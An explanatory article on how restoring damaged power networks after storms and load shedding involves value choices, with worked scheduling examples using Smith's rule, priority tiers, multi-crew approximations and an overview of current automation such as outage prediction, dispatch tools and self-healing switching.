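# Value choices in automated infrastructure restoration and triage

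## What gets decided when a damaged network is restored?

Power restoration means repairing a damaged electricity network and reconnecting the people who depend on it. After a large storm, a utility has far more broken equipment than crews, so most people wait while crews work elsewhere. Broyles-Aplin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern After Action Report*, counted 231,749 customers without power after an ice storm hit Nashville in January 2026, about half the customers of the city's electric utility. The utility took 12 days to reconnect them all.

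The restoration order is the sequence in which crews repair the parts of a damaged network and customers get their service back. In the industry's usage, a customer is one metered account, which could be a flat, a nursing home or a factory. Grid operators face a related problem when nothing has broken but power plants cannot meet demand. They then use load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Who goes without service in either case depends partly on how engineers built the network and partly on whose loss counts for more. People settle the second question in emergency plans, formulas and software settings, often without describing it as a value judgement.

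### From the transmission line to the house

Electricity reaches houses through a network that branches into progressively smaller lines. High-voltage transmission lines carry it from power plants to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Main distribution lines, called feeders, leave each substation, each with its own circuit breaker. Smaller lines, called laterals or taps, branch off the feeders into neighbourhoods. Near the houses, transformers on poles lower the voltage again. At OUC, the municipal utility of Orlando, Florida, one such transformer typically supplies about four homes, each through a separate service line.

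Fewer people depend on each successive layer. According to MidAmerican Energy's *Restoration Priorities* (2021), a substation usually serves several thousand people, a feeder several hundred to more than 1,000 customers, and a tap 20 to a few hundred homes and businesses.

Most distribution networks are radial, meaning each customer has a single path back to the source, and a break anywhere on that path cuts off everyone beyond it. Maritime Electric's *Restoring Power to Customers* therefore warns that the company cannot restore power to a home until electricity can travel safely from the generating source to the substation and then to the home.

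Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2017) state in *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* that crews may repair broken lines in any order, or several at once, but that a repaired line carries power only when every line between it and the source is intact. If the repairs on a house's path finish at times *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the house regains power at *E* = max(*C*₁, *C*₂, …), the time of the last repair.

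Suppose two crews have to repair three broken power lines in a row, each needing five hours of work. If the crews start with the two lines nearest the source, the customers on those lines have power after five hours and the customers at the far end after ten. If they start with the two farthest lines, everybody waits ten hours. No customer gets power sooner under the second plan, so people with quite different values can agree to reject it.

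When lines are broken on two separate branches of the same feeder and only one crew is available, the crew can repair either branch first while the people on the other wait. Deciding who waits is a value choice, meaning a decision about whose loss matters more that engineering facts alone can't settle. Some facts are still relevant, such as how long each repair takes, how many customers it reconnects, and whether one branch has a clinic on it. But they don't determine how to weigh an hour without power at the clinic against an hour without power in forty houses.

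The existing network forces part of the restoration order, but a different network could allow a different order. Hawaiian Electric's *Storm Center* explains that crews can often restore power to large groups of customers by transferring them to an alternate circuit, where one exists. Local generators, or solar panels with batteries, can also keep a cut-off area partly running. Decisions made years ago about which neighbourhoods would get a second line or a battery therefore partly determine today's restoration order.

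### Crews, scarce power and the pile of reports

The term "restoration" tends to cover three separate decisions: which fault gets a crew, who receives power while supply is short, and which damage report someone looks at first.

Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, treat assigning crews and sharing scarce power as distinct but linked decisions. A repair can reconnect a whole area to the main grid, while an area still cut off may have a generator too small to supply all its homes. In simulations on a standard 33-point test network, they found that an isolated area could do better only if crews repaired its supply line sooner, whereas connected areas could gain if the available power were divided differently, even with the same repair schedule. Reassigning crews would do little for a neighbourhood that is short of power because of how the operator divides it.

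Load shedding is the clearest case of dividing the supply, since there may be nothing to repair. ERCOT's *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024) describes a decision split among several bodies. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sets the total demand to be cut. It does so as a last resort, to prevent a blackout of the entire Texas grid that could last days or weeks. Twenty transmission operators then each take a share in proportion to their part of the previous year's peak demand. They and the local distribution companies choose which customers to cut off, usually in rotation, and ERCOT does not know where the hospitals and nursing homes on the local priority lists are. Smaller operators tend to aim for outages of 10 to 30 minutes and larger ones for an hour or more, so the length of a household's outage depends partly on which company serves it. By the rule of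 thumb in ERCOT's *Energy Emergency Alert 3*, one megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak hours, so shedding 1,000 megawatts is equivalent to cutting off about 250,000 homes.

Operators face a similar rationing problem after a total blackout, when most equipment may be intact but without power. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few "black-start" generators that do not. If no live neighbouring grid can help, the next step in the National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption* is to power nuclear plants so that they can shut down safely. Other generating stations follow, then distribution circuits, with known critical loads such as hospitals ahead of the rest. If generation returns slowly, some low-priority loads stay off. Engineering determines much of this sequence, but not which loads count as low-priority.

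The third decision, triage, comes earlier than the other two and gets less attention. In a storm, a utility starts with phone calls, alarms and guesses rather than a list of faults. Most utilities feed these into an outage management system, the software that infers where the faults are, lists them and tracks repairs, and then send people to look. National Grid's *Outage FAQs* describes crews surveying damaged sites and engineers ranking the repairs afterwards, while emergency calls and reports of downed lines take priority. New Hampshire Electric Cooperative's *Electric System Restoration Plan* (2023) gives staff at this small rural utility a script for reports of fallen wires. They ask the caller where the wire is and whether it was connected directly to a house, and they dispatch a crew as a top priority. A fault that nobody has looked at has no estimated repair time and no crew, so if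 a utility ranks reports badly, people wait longer before its ranking of repairs can help them.

### The usual published sequence

Utilities publish the order in which they restore power, and these sequences are similar. They begin with hazards, especially live wires on the ground. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018) then lists six steps, each determined partly by necessity and partly by choice, to varying degrees.

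| Step | What the network forces | What somebody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Lines need a source | Which plant to repair first |
| Transmission lines | A substation needs a live line into it | Which region's line goes first |
| Substations | A feeder needs a live substation | Which substation goes first |
| Essential services: hospitals, nursing homes, fire, police, water | The path to each site must be whole | Which sites are on the list, and that they precede other customers |
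| Lines that return the most customers in the least time | A feeder must work before its side branches can | To count customers, and to count each one alike |
| Individual homes | A service line needs a live line in the street | That single homes come last, whoever lives in them |

The choices in the upper rows are mostly engineering ones. A utility would want the transmission system back early whether it gave priority to factories or to its frailest residents. National Grid's practice of making repairs on major streets before small ones has the same kind of justification, since the substations and main lines that feed the small streets are on the major ones.

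The fifth row, "most customers in the least time", sounds as technical as the others but is different. It gives a nursing home with one meter the same priority as a flat with one meter. Counting people would produce a different order, and counting only people in danger would produce a third. The rule also favours places where many customers share one line. Mao and colleagues point out that sending crews where they can restore the most load may leave small or isolated communities without service for substantially longer.

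The written orders differ in details that matter to particular people. New Hampshire Electric Cooperative, with about 85,000 members, uses ten ranks. Life-threatening hazards come first, then fallen wires on critical routes, then substations. Main feeders "with critical priority" precede other main feeders, and taps with critical priority precede other taps. Individual critical or medical services are eighth. If the service wire is down at the home of someone who needs electrically powered medical equipment, its repair has to wait for the tap in the street, because the wire would carry no power without it. The eighth rank implies that the repair also waits for every other tap in the territory, though it does not need to.

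Low-ranked customers can get help sooner than a utility's ranking suggests. United Illuminating's *How We Restore* lists single homes in the fourth and last class, but in most cases the company works on them at the same time as higher classes, using crews who do not normally do distribution repairs. Municipal officials set the priorities among the company's emergency sites. FirstEnergy's *Service Restoration Process* puts hospitals ahead of main feeders, which must mean that a hospital's own feeder is restored before the others. It also warns that the order may change with conditions.

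### Where a value choice can hide

Optimisation is the mathematical method of finding the best available decision given a goal and a set of limits. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find value choices at every stage of it, from deciding what to measure to deciding to act on the answer. They argue that a method is not ethically neutral simply because it is quantitative. Much the same applies to a restoration rule that was never written as an equation. Value choices can enter through its objective, weights, constraints, data and default.

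The objective is the quantity the rule minimizes or maximizes. It might be customer-hours without power, energy not delivered or money lost, and anything it leaves out gets no weight. Laufer and colleagues add that an omission can be careless or deliberate, and that nobody can tell which from the model alone.

A weight is the number a restoration rule gives to an hour without service for a particular customer, load or site. Tan and colleagues define the harm of an outage as each point's weight multiplied by its hours without power, added up over the network. They suggest that a major hospital should weigh more than a similar amount of residential load, but they leave the numbers to the utilities because setting them is "outside the scope of this paper". That is reasonable in a paper about scheduling, but it means that even with flawless mathematics, whoever sets the weights decides who matters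 more. A rule that doesn't state any weights in effect gives every customer, load or site a weight of one.

A constraint is a limit that a solution must satisfy regardless of the objective. An Ohio regulation, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, requires a utility's restoration plan to give priority to hospitals. Such a rule protects hospitals but no other customers. Laufer and colleagues note that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option over another, so solutions tend to do the bare minimum. They compare two ways of providing transport in a city: private firms maximise profit while giving poor neighbourhoods a minimum level of access, or a public agency maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements take access and cost into account, but residents can end up with very different service. Similarly, a utility that restores hospitals first and then minimises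 total outage hours could produce very different results from one that minimises danger to patients at home within a limit on total delay.

Data can affect who gets power back first, but this is harder to recognise as a value choice because often nobody made a deliberate decision. According to Central Hudson's *Minimizing Outages*, the company's outage management system locates a fault more accurately when more customers call. The software is therefore likely to locate faults less accurately on streets where few people live or few can call. Nashville Scene reported that customers in Nashville could not report outages at all during the first days of the 2026 storm. Priority lists can also miss people and sites that have not identified themselves to the company. NYSEG's *How We Restore Power* invites sites that offer essential services to register. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities'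 *Standards of Performance for Emergency Preparation and Restoration of Service* requires electric companies to have procedures for giving priority to life-support customers, but defines them as people who have documented their medical condition to the company. A patient on a ventilator who never sent the paperwork is listed as an ordinary customer and queued accordingly, even though no one judged their ventilator less important.

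The default is what happens when nobody intervenes, and in some cases nobody can. When a sudden loss of generation lowers the grid's frequency, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages, typically after about 0.2 seconds. The only human judgement involved is the engineers' earlier choice of blocks. Slower procedures have defaults as well. AEP Texas tells all customers to assume that their power could go out without warning during load shedding, and does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply even to those it has designated as critical load. A household that needs an exception has to obtain it before the emergency, or find someone with the authority and time to grant it during the emergency.

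### Water, gas, telephones and roads

Other networks face the same decisions, and they complicate the electrical ones because the networks depend on one another. Gas pumping stations keep up the pressure in pipelines that supply gas-fired power plants. The National Academies place these stations among the first loads to receive power after a blackout, ahead of many sites that most people would call more important, because hospitals get their electricity sooner if the gas is flowing. Operators also need communications to see and control the grid, so the National Academies want communications restored at the same time as power rather than after it. Electricity companies include water systems on their own lists of essential services, and Mao and colleagues cite research on scheduling repairs to power, water and gas networks together.

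Duties to individuals differ between networks. The Massachusetts rules on emergency restoration cover both gas and electric companies, but only electric companies must have procedures for prioritising life-support customers.

The same crews are needed to clear roads and restore power, because a fallen line can block a street and only the utility can make it safe to clear. New Hampshire Electric Cooperative has the agency that reports blocked roads rank them by criteria such as access to hospitals and shelters and the passage of rescue vehicles, and its crews start with the highest priority. In a major storm, the number of these calls prolongs the overall restoration. The cooperative's plan therefore allows it or a town to move crews from clearing roads to restoring power when public health or safety requires it, provided they tell the other towns and the state's emergency centre.

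## How does a formula turn values into a queue?

The network's constraints determine part of the repair order, but a dispatcher still has a list of repairs that could go in any order. Four such repairs allow 24 orders, and ten allow more than three million. The dispatcher can choose one by using a formula to score each order. A common score is the sum of weighted waiting times, which Tan and colleagues call harm. For a single crew, the dispatcher can find the order with the lowest total by doing one division per repair and sorting the repairs by the results.

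### Smith's rule

Suppose one crew has several repairs to make, none of which depends on another. Repair *j* takes *p*ⱼ hours, and the people waiting for it have a combined weight of *w*ⱼ. If the crew finishes repair *j* at time *C*ⱼ, the goal is to minimise the sum of all the *w*ⱼ*C*ⱼ. Smith (1956) showed in *Various optimizers for single‐stage production* that the crew can do this by working in descending order of *w*/*p*, the weight divided by the repair time. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, count Smith's work among the first publications in scheduling theory and give a proof that involves only two neighbouring jobs.

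Take any order in which repair *i* comes immediately before repair *j*, and swap them. Nothing before the pair changes. Everything after the pair starts when it did before, because the two repairs together take just as long. So only two waits are different. The people behind *j* get power *p*ᵢ hours sooner, which saves *w*ⱼ*p*ᵢ. The people behind *i* wait *p*ⱼ hours longer, which adds *w*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. The swap lowers the total if

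*w*ⱼ*p*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, which is the same as *w*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ > *w*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

If an order puts a lower ratio immediately before a higher one, swapping the two improves it, so that order can't be the best. The best order therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Swapping two equal ratios changes nothing, so all orders that run this way are equally good.

Goemans and Williamson (2000) calculate the same total by multiplying the length of each repair by the combined weight of everyone still waiting while the crew works on it, then adding up the results. This makes it easier to see that a long repair needs a lot of weight to go early, because everyone further down the list has to wait through it too.

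The industry's usual policy, which the Edison Electric Institute describes, is to reconnect the most customers in the least time. Tan and colleagues point out that this is close to Smith's ratio with customers as the weight. FirstEnergy starts with the outages that affect the most customers, so it ranks by *w* alone and ignores how long each repair takes. If every repair had the same weight, Smith's ratio would put the shortest repair first, as would a crew judged by the number of repairs it completed.

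### Four faults, four queues

The rule doesn't determine what the weight should count. In the invented example below, one crew has four faults to repair on separate branches. A device-dependent resident is someone who needs electrically powered medical equipment at home.

| Fault | Repair hours | Customers | Loss per hour | Device-dependent residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, business district | 8 | 400 | $60,000 | 2 |
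| B, suburb | 4 | 2,000 | $10,000 | 10 |
| C, rural branch | 6 | 240 | $1,000 | 24 |
| D, water pump | 5 | 50 | $4,000 | 1 |

If the weight is the number of customers, the ratios are 500 for B, 50 for A, 40 for C and 10 for D, so the crew repairs them in that order. If the weight is money, A comes first at $7,500 of hourly loss per hour of repair, followed by B at $2,500, D at $800 and C at about $167. If the weight is the number of device-dependent residents, C comes first with a ratio of 4, followed by B at 2.5, A at 0.25 and D at 0.2. Under a fourth policy, the crew goes to the critical facility first and then goes by customers.

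| Policy | Order | Hours C waits | Customer-hours | Loss | Resident-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | B-A-C-D | 18 | 18,270 | $870,000 | 519 |
| Money | A-B-D-C | 23 | 33,570 | $691,000 | 705 |
| Device-dependent residents | C-B-A-D | 6 | 29,790 | $1,278,000 | 303 |
| Critical facility, then customers | D-B-A-C | 23 | 30,570 | $1,153,000 | 681 |

The last three columns show the total wait for all customers, the total money lost, and the total wait for device-dependent residents. The first three policies each do best on their own measure, as Smith's rule guarantees. The rural branch waits from 6 to 23 hours depending on the policy, even though the damage, crew and repair times are the same in every row.

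Some of these rankings are close enough that a different time estimate could change them. Under the customer policy, C has a ratio of 40 and A has 50. If the estimate for the rural repair had been four and a half hours instead of six, C would have gone ahead of the business district.

Minimising the longest wait requires no weights, but it gives no way to choose between the orders here. The crew needs 8 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 23 hours in total, so whoever is last waits 23 hours in all 24 orders. A fairness objective that multiplies each wait by a vulnerability score and then minimises the largest result can distinguish between them, but someone has to supply the scores.

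### The price inside an order

Moving from the money order to the device order adds $587,000 of loss and saves 402 resident-hours, which is about $1,460 per resident-hour. An operator who picks the device order over the money order acts as if sparing a device-dependent resident an hour without power is worth at least that much, even if no one has written the figure down.

This is an average, though, and there are orders in between. Suppose the operator puts a price on a resident-hour, adds it to the hourly loss, and applies Smith's rule to the combined weight. As the price rises, adjacent repairs in the queue swap places one pair at a time.

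| Price of a resident-hour | Best order | Loss | Resident-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $167 | A-B-D-C | $691,000 | 705 |
| $167 to $1,556 | A-B-C-D | $710,000 | 591 |
| $1,556 to $1,956 | A-C-B-D | $766,000 | 555 |
| $1,956 to $2,222 | C-A-B-D | $1,118,000 | 375 |
| Above $2,222 | C-B-A-D | $1,278,000 | 303 |

The first swap puts the rural branch ahead of the pump, which costs $19,000 and saves 114 resident-hours, or $167 each. The last swap puts the suburb ahead of the business district and costs $2,222 for each resident-hour it saves. The $1,460 figure comes from comparing the two extreme orders, but an operator who valued a resident-hour at that amount should choose neither of them. They tie with a combined score of about $1.72 million, and A-B-C-D beats both at $1.57 million. Comparing only the extremes makes protecting the residents look like an all-or-nothing expense, when the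 first swap alone achieves more than a quarter of the saving for about 3% of the cost.

An implied price also depends on the storm. If the rural repair took three hours instead of six, C would overtake the business district at about $925 per resident-hour instead of $1,956. A utility that always restores device-dependent residents first therefore sets a different implied price in each storm, while a utility with a fixed price will sometimes put the same residents first and sometimes third. An operator's choice reveals only a range of prices, and only if the operator considered nothing but money and device-dependent residents. The figures for both are estimates, with problems of their own.

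The order changes only when one ratio passes another, so most changes to a weight have no effect and a few have a large one. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (2026) simulated two weights for a data centre that shared scarce power with other critical facilities. With 30% of the normal supply, the data centre got all of the power when its weight was 0.5, but the other facilities came first when it was 0.25.

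Using one weight for everybody doesn't avoid the problem either, because the result depends on what the weight multiplies. Mao and colleagues gave every location the same value of lost load, $2,000 per megawatt-hour. This value is an estimate in money of the harm from each unit of electricity not supplied, so a home that uses twice as much electricity counts twice as much. In their lowest-cost plan, an area with fairly low demand and no generator of its own stayed completely dark for 17 of the 24 hours. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) measures restoration by multiplying each restored load by a priority weight, and separately reports how much critical load came back. Priority weights can correct for heavy use, but only if somebody sets them with that in mind.

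### Strict tiers

The order D-B-A-C comes from a strict tier, which puts everything in the upper class before anything in the lower one, whatever the weights or repair times. Customer weights alone would put the pump last, since its branch has 50 customers. Smith's rule would put it first only if an hour without the pump counted for more than an hour without power for 2,500 customers. The tier puts the pump first without anyone stating that figure, and would still do so if the pump took 50 hours to repair, when the threshold would be 25,000 customers.

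Compared with the customer order, the tier gets the pump running 18 hours sooner but adds $283,000 of loss, 162 resident-hours and 12,300 customer-hours. None of the three measures in the table includes the people who drink the water. If the pump supplied 5,000 homes and the utility counted them, the pump would come first under ordinary customer weights. A tier often stands in for a benefit that nobody has entered in the data. It's a crude substitute, because it gives a pump that supplies a town the same priority as one that supplies a golf course, as long as both are on the list.

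A better argument for tiers is that some harms shouldn't be outweighed by any number of small ones. With weights, enough warm fridges will outrank a hospital. Tiers rule that out, and people can check them afterwards without knowing any numbers, by looking at whether a shop got power before the hospital when the crew had a choice. The drawback is that the smallest gain in the upper tier outranks any loss below it.

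Some mathematical models have priority tiers built in. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load a criticality between 0 and 1 and defines a priority-based set as one in which no load is more critical than any load outside it. An operator who sheds such a set never cuts off a hospital while a less critical shop stays on. The definition uses only the ranking, so a hospital rated 0.9 can't be cut off before a shop, whether the shop is rated 0.8 or 0.1. According to the paper, local authorities, utilities and system operators need to work together to set these values.

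Other models approximate tiers with very unequal weights. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) sets its weights orders of magnitude apart, with generators far above loads, and loads far above lines and storage. Starting with generators makes engineering sense because the loads need them. But in general, widely spaced weights act as tiers only until enough low-weight items add up to outweigh a high-weight one. If a hospital counts a thousand times as much as a house, a repair that restores 1,001 houses goes before an equally long repair that restores the hospital. The same weights could therefore protect the hospital in every small storm but not in a large one.

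### Repairs that depend on other repairs

Smith's rule assumes that each repair restores power to the people behind it, but in a radial network a repair often doesn't. Suppose the rural branch (C) hangs off the line that feeds the pump (D), so that C has no power until the crew has repaired both, and suppose the utility weights device-dependent residents. Among the repairs that would restore power as soon as they are finished, the suburb (B) has a ratio of 2.5, the business district (A) 0.25 and the pump 0.2. A dispatcher who looks only at those ratios works in the order B-A-D-C. The 24 residents on the rural branch then wait 23 hours, even though the rule was meant to help them, and the total wait is 633 resident-hours.

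Judging the pump repair only by the pump's own branch undervalues it. D and C together serve 25 residents for 11 hours of work, or about 2.3 residents per hour, which ranks the pair just behind the suburb and well ahead of the business district. The order B-D-C-A reduces the total to 455 resident-hours.

Tan and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each damaged line, they calculate the ratio of total weight to total repair time for the line together with each possible connected group of damaged lines beyond it, and keep the highest ratio. The crew then always repairs the available line with the highest ratio. With one crew and a radial network, this gives the best possible order. Lenstra and Shmoys describe fast methods for some more complicated patterns of dependence, but when the dependencies can take any form, even the one-crew problem is NP-hard. No known method always finds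 the best answer to an NP-hard problem without the computing time growing impractically fast as the problem gets bigger.

Switches change which repairs depend on each other. *Post-disaster Repair Scheduling in Partially Automated Electricity Distribution Networks* (2019) assumes that all customers in a section of the network regain power at the same time, once every repair in the section is finished and power can reach it.

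High-voltage transmission grids are harder still, because power can reach a place by several routes. A repaired line's contribution depends on which other lines already work, so lines can't be given fixed weights and sorted. In *Recursive Restoration Refinement*, Rhodes, Coffrin and Roald (2022) call this the component repair priority problem, which is to decide where to focus repairs over time so that the grid can deliver as much power as possible. They simulated 60 patterns of damage on six test grids and compared several methods, including the established practice of repairing the largest lines first. In the 42 cases that an exact method could solve within ten hours, the best plans served an average of 93.6% of demand over the restoration, compared with 77.2% for repairing the largest lines first.

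Rhodes and colleagues propose a method that splits the damaged lines into an earlier and a later half, then keeps splitting each half until every line has a place in the queue. It served 93.4% in the same cases, and on the larger ones it was often about a thousand times faster than the alternatives. They also noticed that good plans tend to connect generators to nearby loads in small islands first and build one large grid later.

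These gains come from replacing habit with better planning while the values stay fixed, and 16 percentage points is a large difference. The objective still reflects a value choice, because it adds up megawatts and counts a megawatt at a smelter the same as one in a district full of nursing homes. *Distribution Grid Reconfiguration and Restoration via Linearizable Multi-phase Power Flow Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of objective for local networks and maximises the total energy served.

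### Several crews

With more than one crew, sorting by ratio can fail to minimize total customer-hours even when the repairs are independent. Suppose two crews face two one-hour repairs with 100 customers each and a two-hour repair with 190 customers. The ratios are 100, 100 and 95, so under Smith's rule the crews do the short repairs first. One crew then starts the long repair and finishes it at hour three, for a total of 770 customer-hours. If one crew starts with the long repair while the other does both short ones, the total is 680.

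Tan and colleagues use a simple network to prove that scheduling several crews is NP-hard. In this network, a separate damaged line runs from a single source to each group of customers. Scheduling repairs on it is the same problem as scheduling jobs with different weights on identical machines, which mathematicians already knew to be NP-hard. A fast exact method for scheduling repairs on every distribution network would therefore solve that problem too.

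With several crews, the utility can get a good approximation to the best schedule by working out the best order for one crew and giving each crew the next repair on that list when it becomes free. Tan and colleagues show that with *m* crews the resulting harm is never more than 2 − 1/*m* times the lowest possible. Their proof compares the real situation with two imaginary ones, a single crew and a crew for every fault. Using *m* crews can at best divide the single-crew harm by *m*, and it can't do better than having a crew for every fault. The bound follows because the waits produced by the list are no longer than a weighted average of the waits in those two cases. It is 1.5 times the minimum for two crews and 1.9 times for ten.

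Results are usually much closer than that. In 1,000 trials on a small test network with two crews, most of the schedules were within 10% of the best. On a network with about 2,500 lines and ten crews, the method took two and a half minutes. About halfway through the restoration, it had brought back roughly 10% more of the network than the FirstEnergy and Edison Electric Institute rules, but all three finished at almost the same time. The weights in these tests were random, apart from one extremely important location, so the tests show how well the method follows a given set of weights, not which weights a utility should use.

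Adding crews also makes the choice of weights matter less. With two crews in the four-fault example, the schedule that minimises financial loss results in $570,000 of losses and 401 resident-hours for device-dependent residents. The schedule that minimises those residents' hours results in $810,000 and 219 resident-hours. The difference in financial loss is $240,000, down from $587,000 with one crew. With four crews it disappears, because each fault has its own crew and no repair waits for another. Minimising the longest wait also becomes a usable rule with two crews, because the finishing time depends on how the work is divided between them.

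All of this assumes that the dispatcher has a complete list of faults and knows how long each will take to repair. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, faults appear at random times and places, crews have to travel between them, and repair times are uncertain. The utility uses past records to judge where new faults are likely, and revises crews' routes as faults appear. A district with few known faults at midnight may have eight by morning, so dividing the known faults equally between crews can leave some customers waiting much longer than others.

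Lenstra and Shmoys show that in Smith's problem, where all the jobs are available at the start, a single crew gains nothing by abandoning a half-finished repair or standing idle. Either can be worthwhile when new jobs arrive over time. For example, a crew two hours into an eight-hour job may do more good by leaving it for a newly reported fault at a hospital.

### When waiting does sudden harm

Tan and colleagues write in their introduction that the costs of an outage rise exponentially with its length. But their formula, like Smith's, adds the same amount for the twentieth hour as for the first. The mathematics depends on this assumption, but it's often wrong. Food in a freezer is fine for a while and then spoils, and a person on a ventilator is safe until the battery runs out.

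*Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to costs that vary with time, provided they meet certain simple conditions. Deadlines that differ from place to place are harder to handle, because a single ratio can't express both how much a place matters and how long it can hold out. Lenstra and Shmoys devote a separate chapter to minimising the weighted number of late jobs.

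Suppose the water pump has a backup generator with fuel for ten hours, which gives the crew a deadline. They can then repair the suburb first and still fix the pump's fault by hour nine, so the water never stops. This order, B-D-A-C, totals 9,800 fewer customer-hours than the strict tier. A tier would allow it if it required continuous water pressure rather than requiring the crew to repair the pump first.

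Batteries can run down across a whole area too. In the simulation by Mao and colleagues, places that relied on solar panels and storage began to lose part of their service around five in the afternoon, as the sunlight faded. Such an area may have little need for a crew at noon but need one urgently by evening. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* likewise allows that a load's criticality may change as an outage gets longer.

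Suppose each device-dependent resident has a battery, and harm begins only when it runs out. If the batteries last 18 hours, the order A-B-C-D restores power to the rural branch just in time. Only the battery of the one resident on the pump's branch runs out, as under the device order, but the loss is $568,000 lower. If the batteries last 12 hours, 25 run out under A-B-C-D and three under B-C-A-D. The number of residents and the repair times are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those would give the same answer.

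With five-hour batteries, no repair order can restore power to the 24 people on the rural branch in time, because that repair alone takes six hours. If the formula counts only the people whose batteries run out, repairing the branch sooner would not improve the score, even though those people are in more danger than anyone else on the list. They need a portable generator or a ride to a hospital, and the repair queue includes neither.

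## How much do machines decide now, and where do their priorities come from?

As of late 2026, software that reconfigures a damaged grid without human approval mostly follows fixed switching rules. Software that proposes the order in which crews should work leaves the final decision to a dispatcher. Systems that learn an order by trial and error, or get one from a language model, have so far appeared mainly in simulations.

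These levels roughly match the definition in a September 2026 order from New York's utility regulator. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order requires utilities to list their uses of AI and covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. How much a machine decides doesn't determine where its priorities come from. A relay that acts too fast for anyone to stop it may follow a list that an engineer wrote by hand, while a program that only gives advice may rank districts by a pattern in old records that nobody chose.

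### Predicting damage

Utilities publicly describe using AI mostly for prediction and inspection. Utility Dive reports that New York utilities use it to forecast outages and demand, Con Edison uses it to find equipment problems early, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. None of these uses involves ranking storm damage from photographs. The drone analysis can still affect who loses power, because trimming the trees on a street makes its power line less likely to fail in the next storm.

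Researchers have built models to predict where outages will happen. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) used 14 months of data from Detroit, and its model correctly classified 75.5% of cases in storms left out of the training data. One predictor was a social vulnerability index, which uses census data to estimate how badly a disaster is likely to hit an area's residents. An increase of one standard deviation in the index raised the odds of an outage by 49%, which would take a tract with a 10% chance to about 14%. A utility that stationed crews near the predicted outages would therefore send more of them to vulnerable districts, even if it had never decided to favour those districts.

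Most existing prediction work estimates how long an outage or its repair will last, according to *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026). These estimates can affect which repairs come first, because Smith's rule ranks repairs by weight divided by expected length. If a model overestimates repair times in one district by 50%, the ratio for each repair there falls by a third, and those repairs may move down the queue.

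### Recommending where crews go

Engineers at Eversource, a New England utility, have built a tool for the crews who inspect damage before repairs start (Shah, Tajmajer and colleagues, 2025, *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information*). The tool reads the open reports in the outage management system and each crew's last known position, then proposes each crew's next three visits. An operator can accept, edit or reject the proposals, or lock a crew to a particular job. Once the operator approves the plan, the first visit stays fixed, but the tool can revise the other two as reports arrive.

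The tool ranks reports first by whether they involve a priority customer or critical location, then by the number of customers affected, and then by age. It converts each report's rank into a score in units of distance and subtracts the crew's road distance to the report. A nearby report can therefore score higher than a distant one that ranks above it. For example, if a hospital's rank were worth 50 miles more than an ordinary fault's, the ordinary fault would score higher for a crew next door to it and 60 miles from the hospital. Shah and colleagues don't publish the conversion from ranks to miles, although it determines how far out of its way a crew will go for a hospital.

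Shah and colleagues tested the tool by replaying a storm from March 2025, with 27 crews and 272 reports. The crews' total travel fell from 1,930 miles to 1,229. Simply sending each crew to the nearest report reduced it to 1,250, so most of the saving didn't depend on priorities. Each crew's first three visits covered 631 customers in total, up from 446 in the real storm. A policy that gave more weight to customer numbers covered 759 and required 51 more miles of travel than the tool. The simulation left out the safety holds and blocked roads that the real crews faced, so it probably exaggerates all the savings. A replay of one storm is weaker evidence than a season of live use, though Shah and colleagues call the tool deployable.

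More comprehensive optimisers plan repairs, generators and switching together, but *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) notes that they assume full knowledge of the system and the damage.

### Acting without waiting for approval

Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), which utilities often advertise as "self-healing", is the main example of software that reconnects customers on its own. Suppose a feeder serves 1,200 customers in four equal sections separated by switches, and a tree falls on the line in the second section. The substation breaker opens and everybody loses power. Sensors locate the fault by detecting which switches the fault current passed through. The software opens the switches on both sides of the fault, closes the breaker to restore the first section, and connects the third and fourth sections to a neighbouring feeder. Within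 about a minute, 900 customers have power again and 300 are waiting for a crew. That is a 75% reduction in the number of customers without power, the most that T&D World reports for Duke Energy Florida's system.

The wiring determines most of this order. If the neighbouring feeder joins at the far end and has room for only 300 more customers, the fourth section gets power and the third doesn't, regardless of who lives there. National Grid says that when a storm causes several faults at once, FLISR can restore undamaged sections where there is enough capacity and suitable switching. Here too, planners made the value choice earlier, when they decided which feeders get the equipment.

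Coverage differs greatly between utilities. Duke Energy Florida's system covers 82% of its customers. Entergy's system covers about 25% of its circuits across four southern states, according to the company's *Self-healing networks improve reliability for more than 500,000 customers*. National Grid's system covered 6.4% of its New York customers in March 2024, according to T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*. Megaproject's copy of the article gives about 9% after an expansion in 2025.

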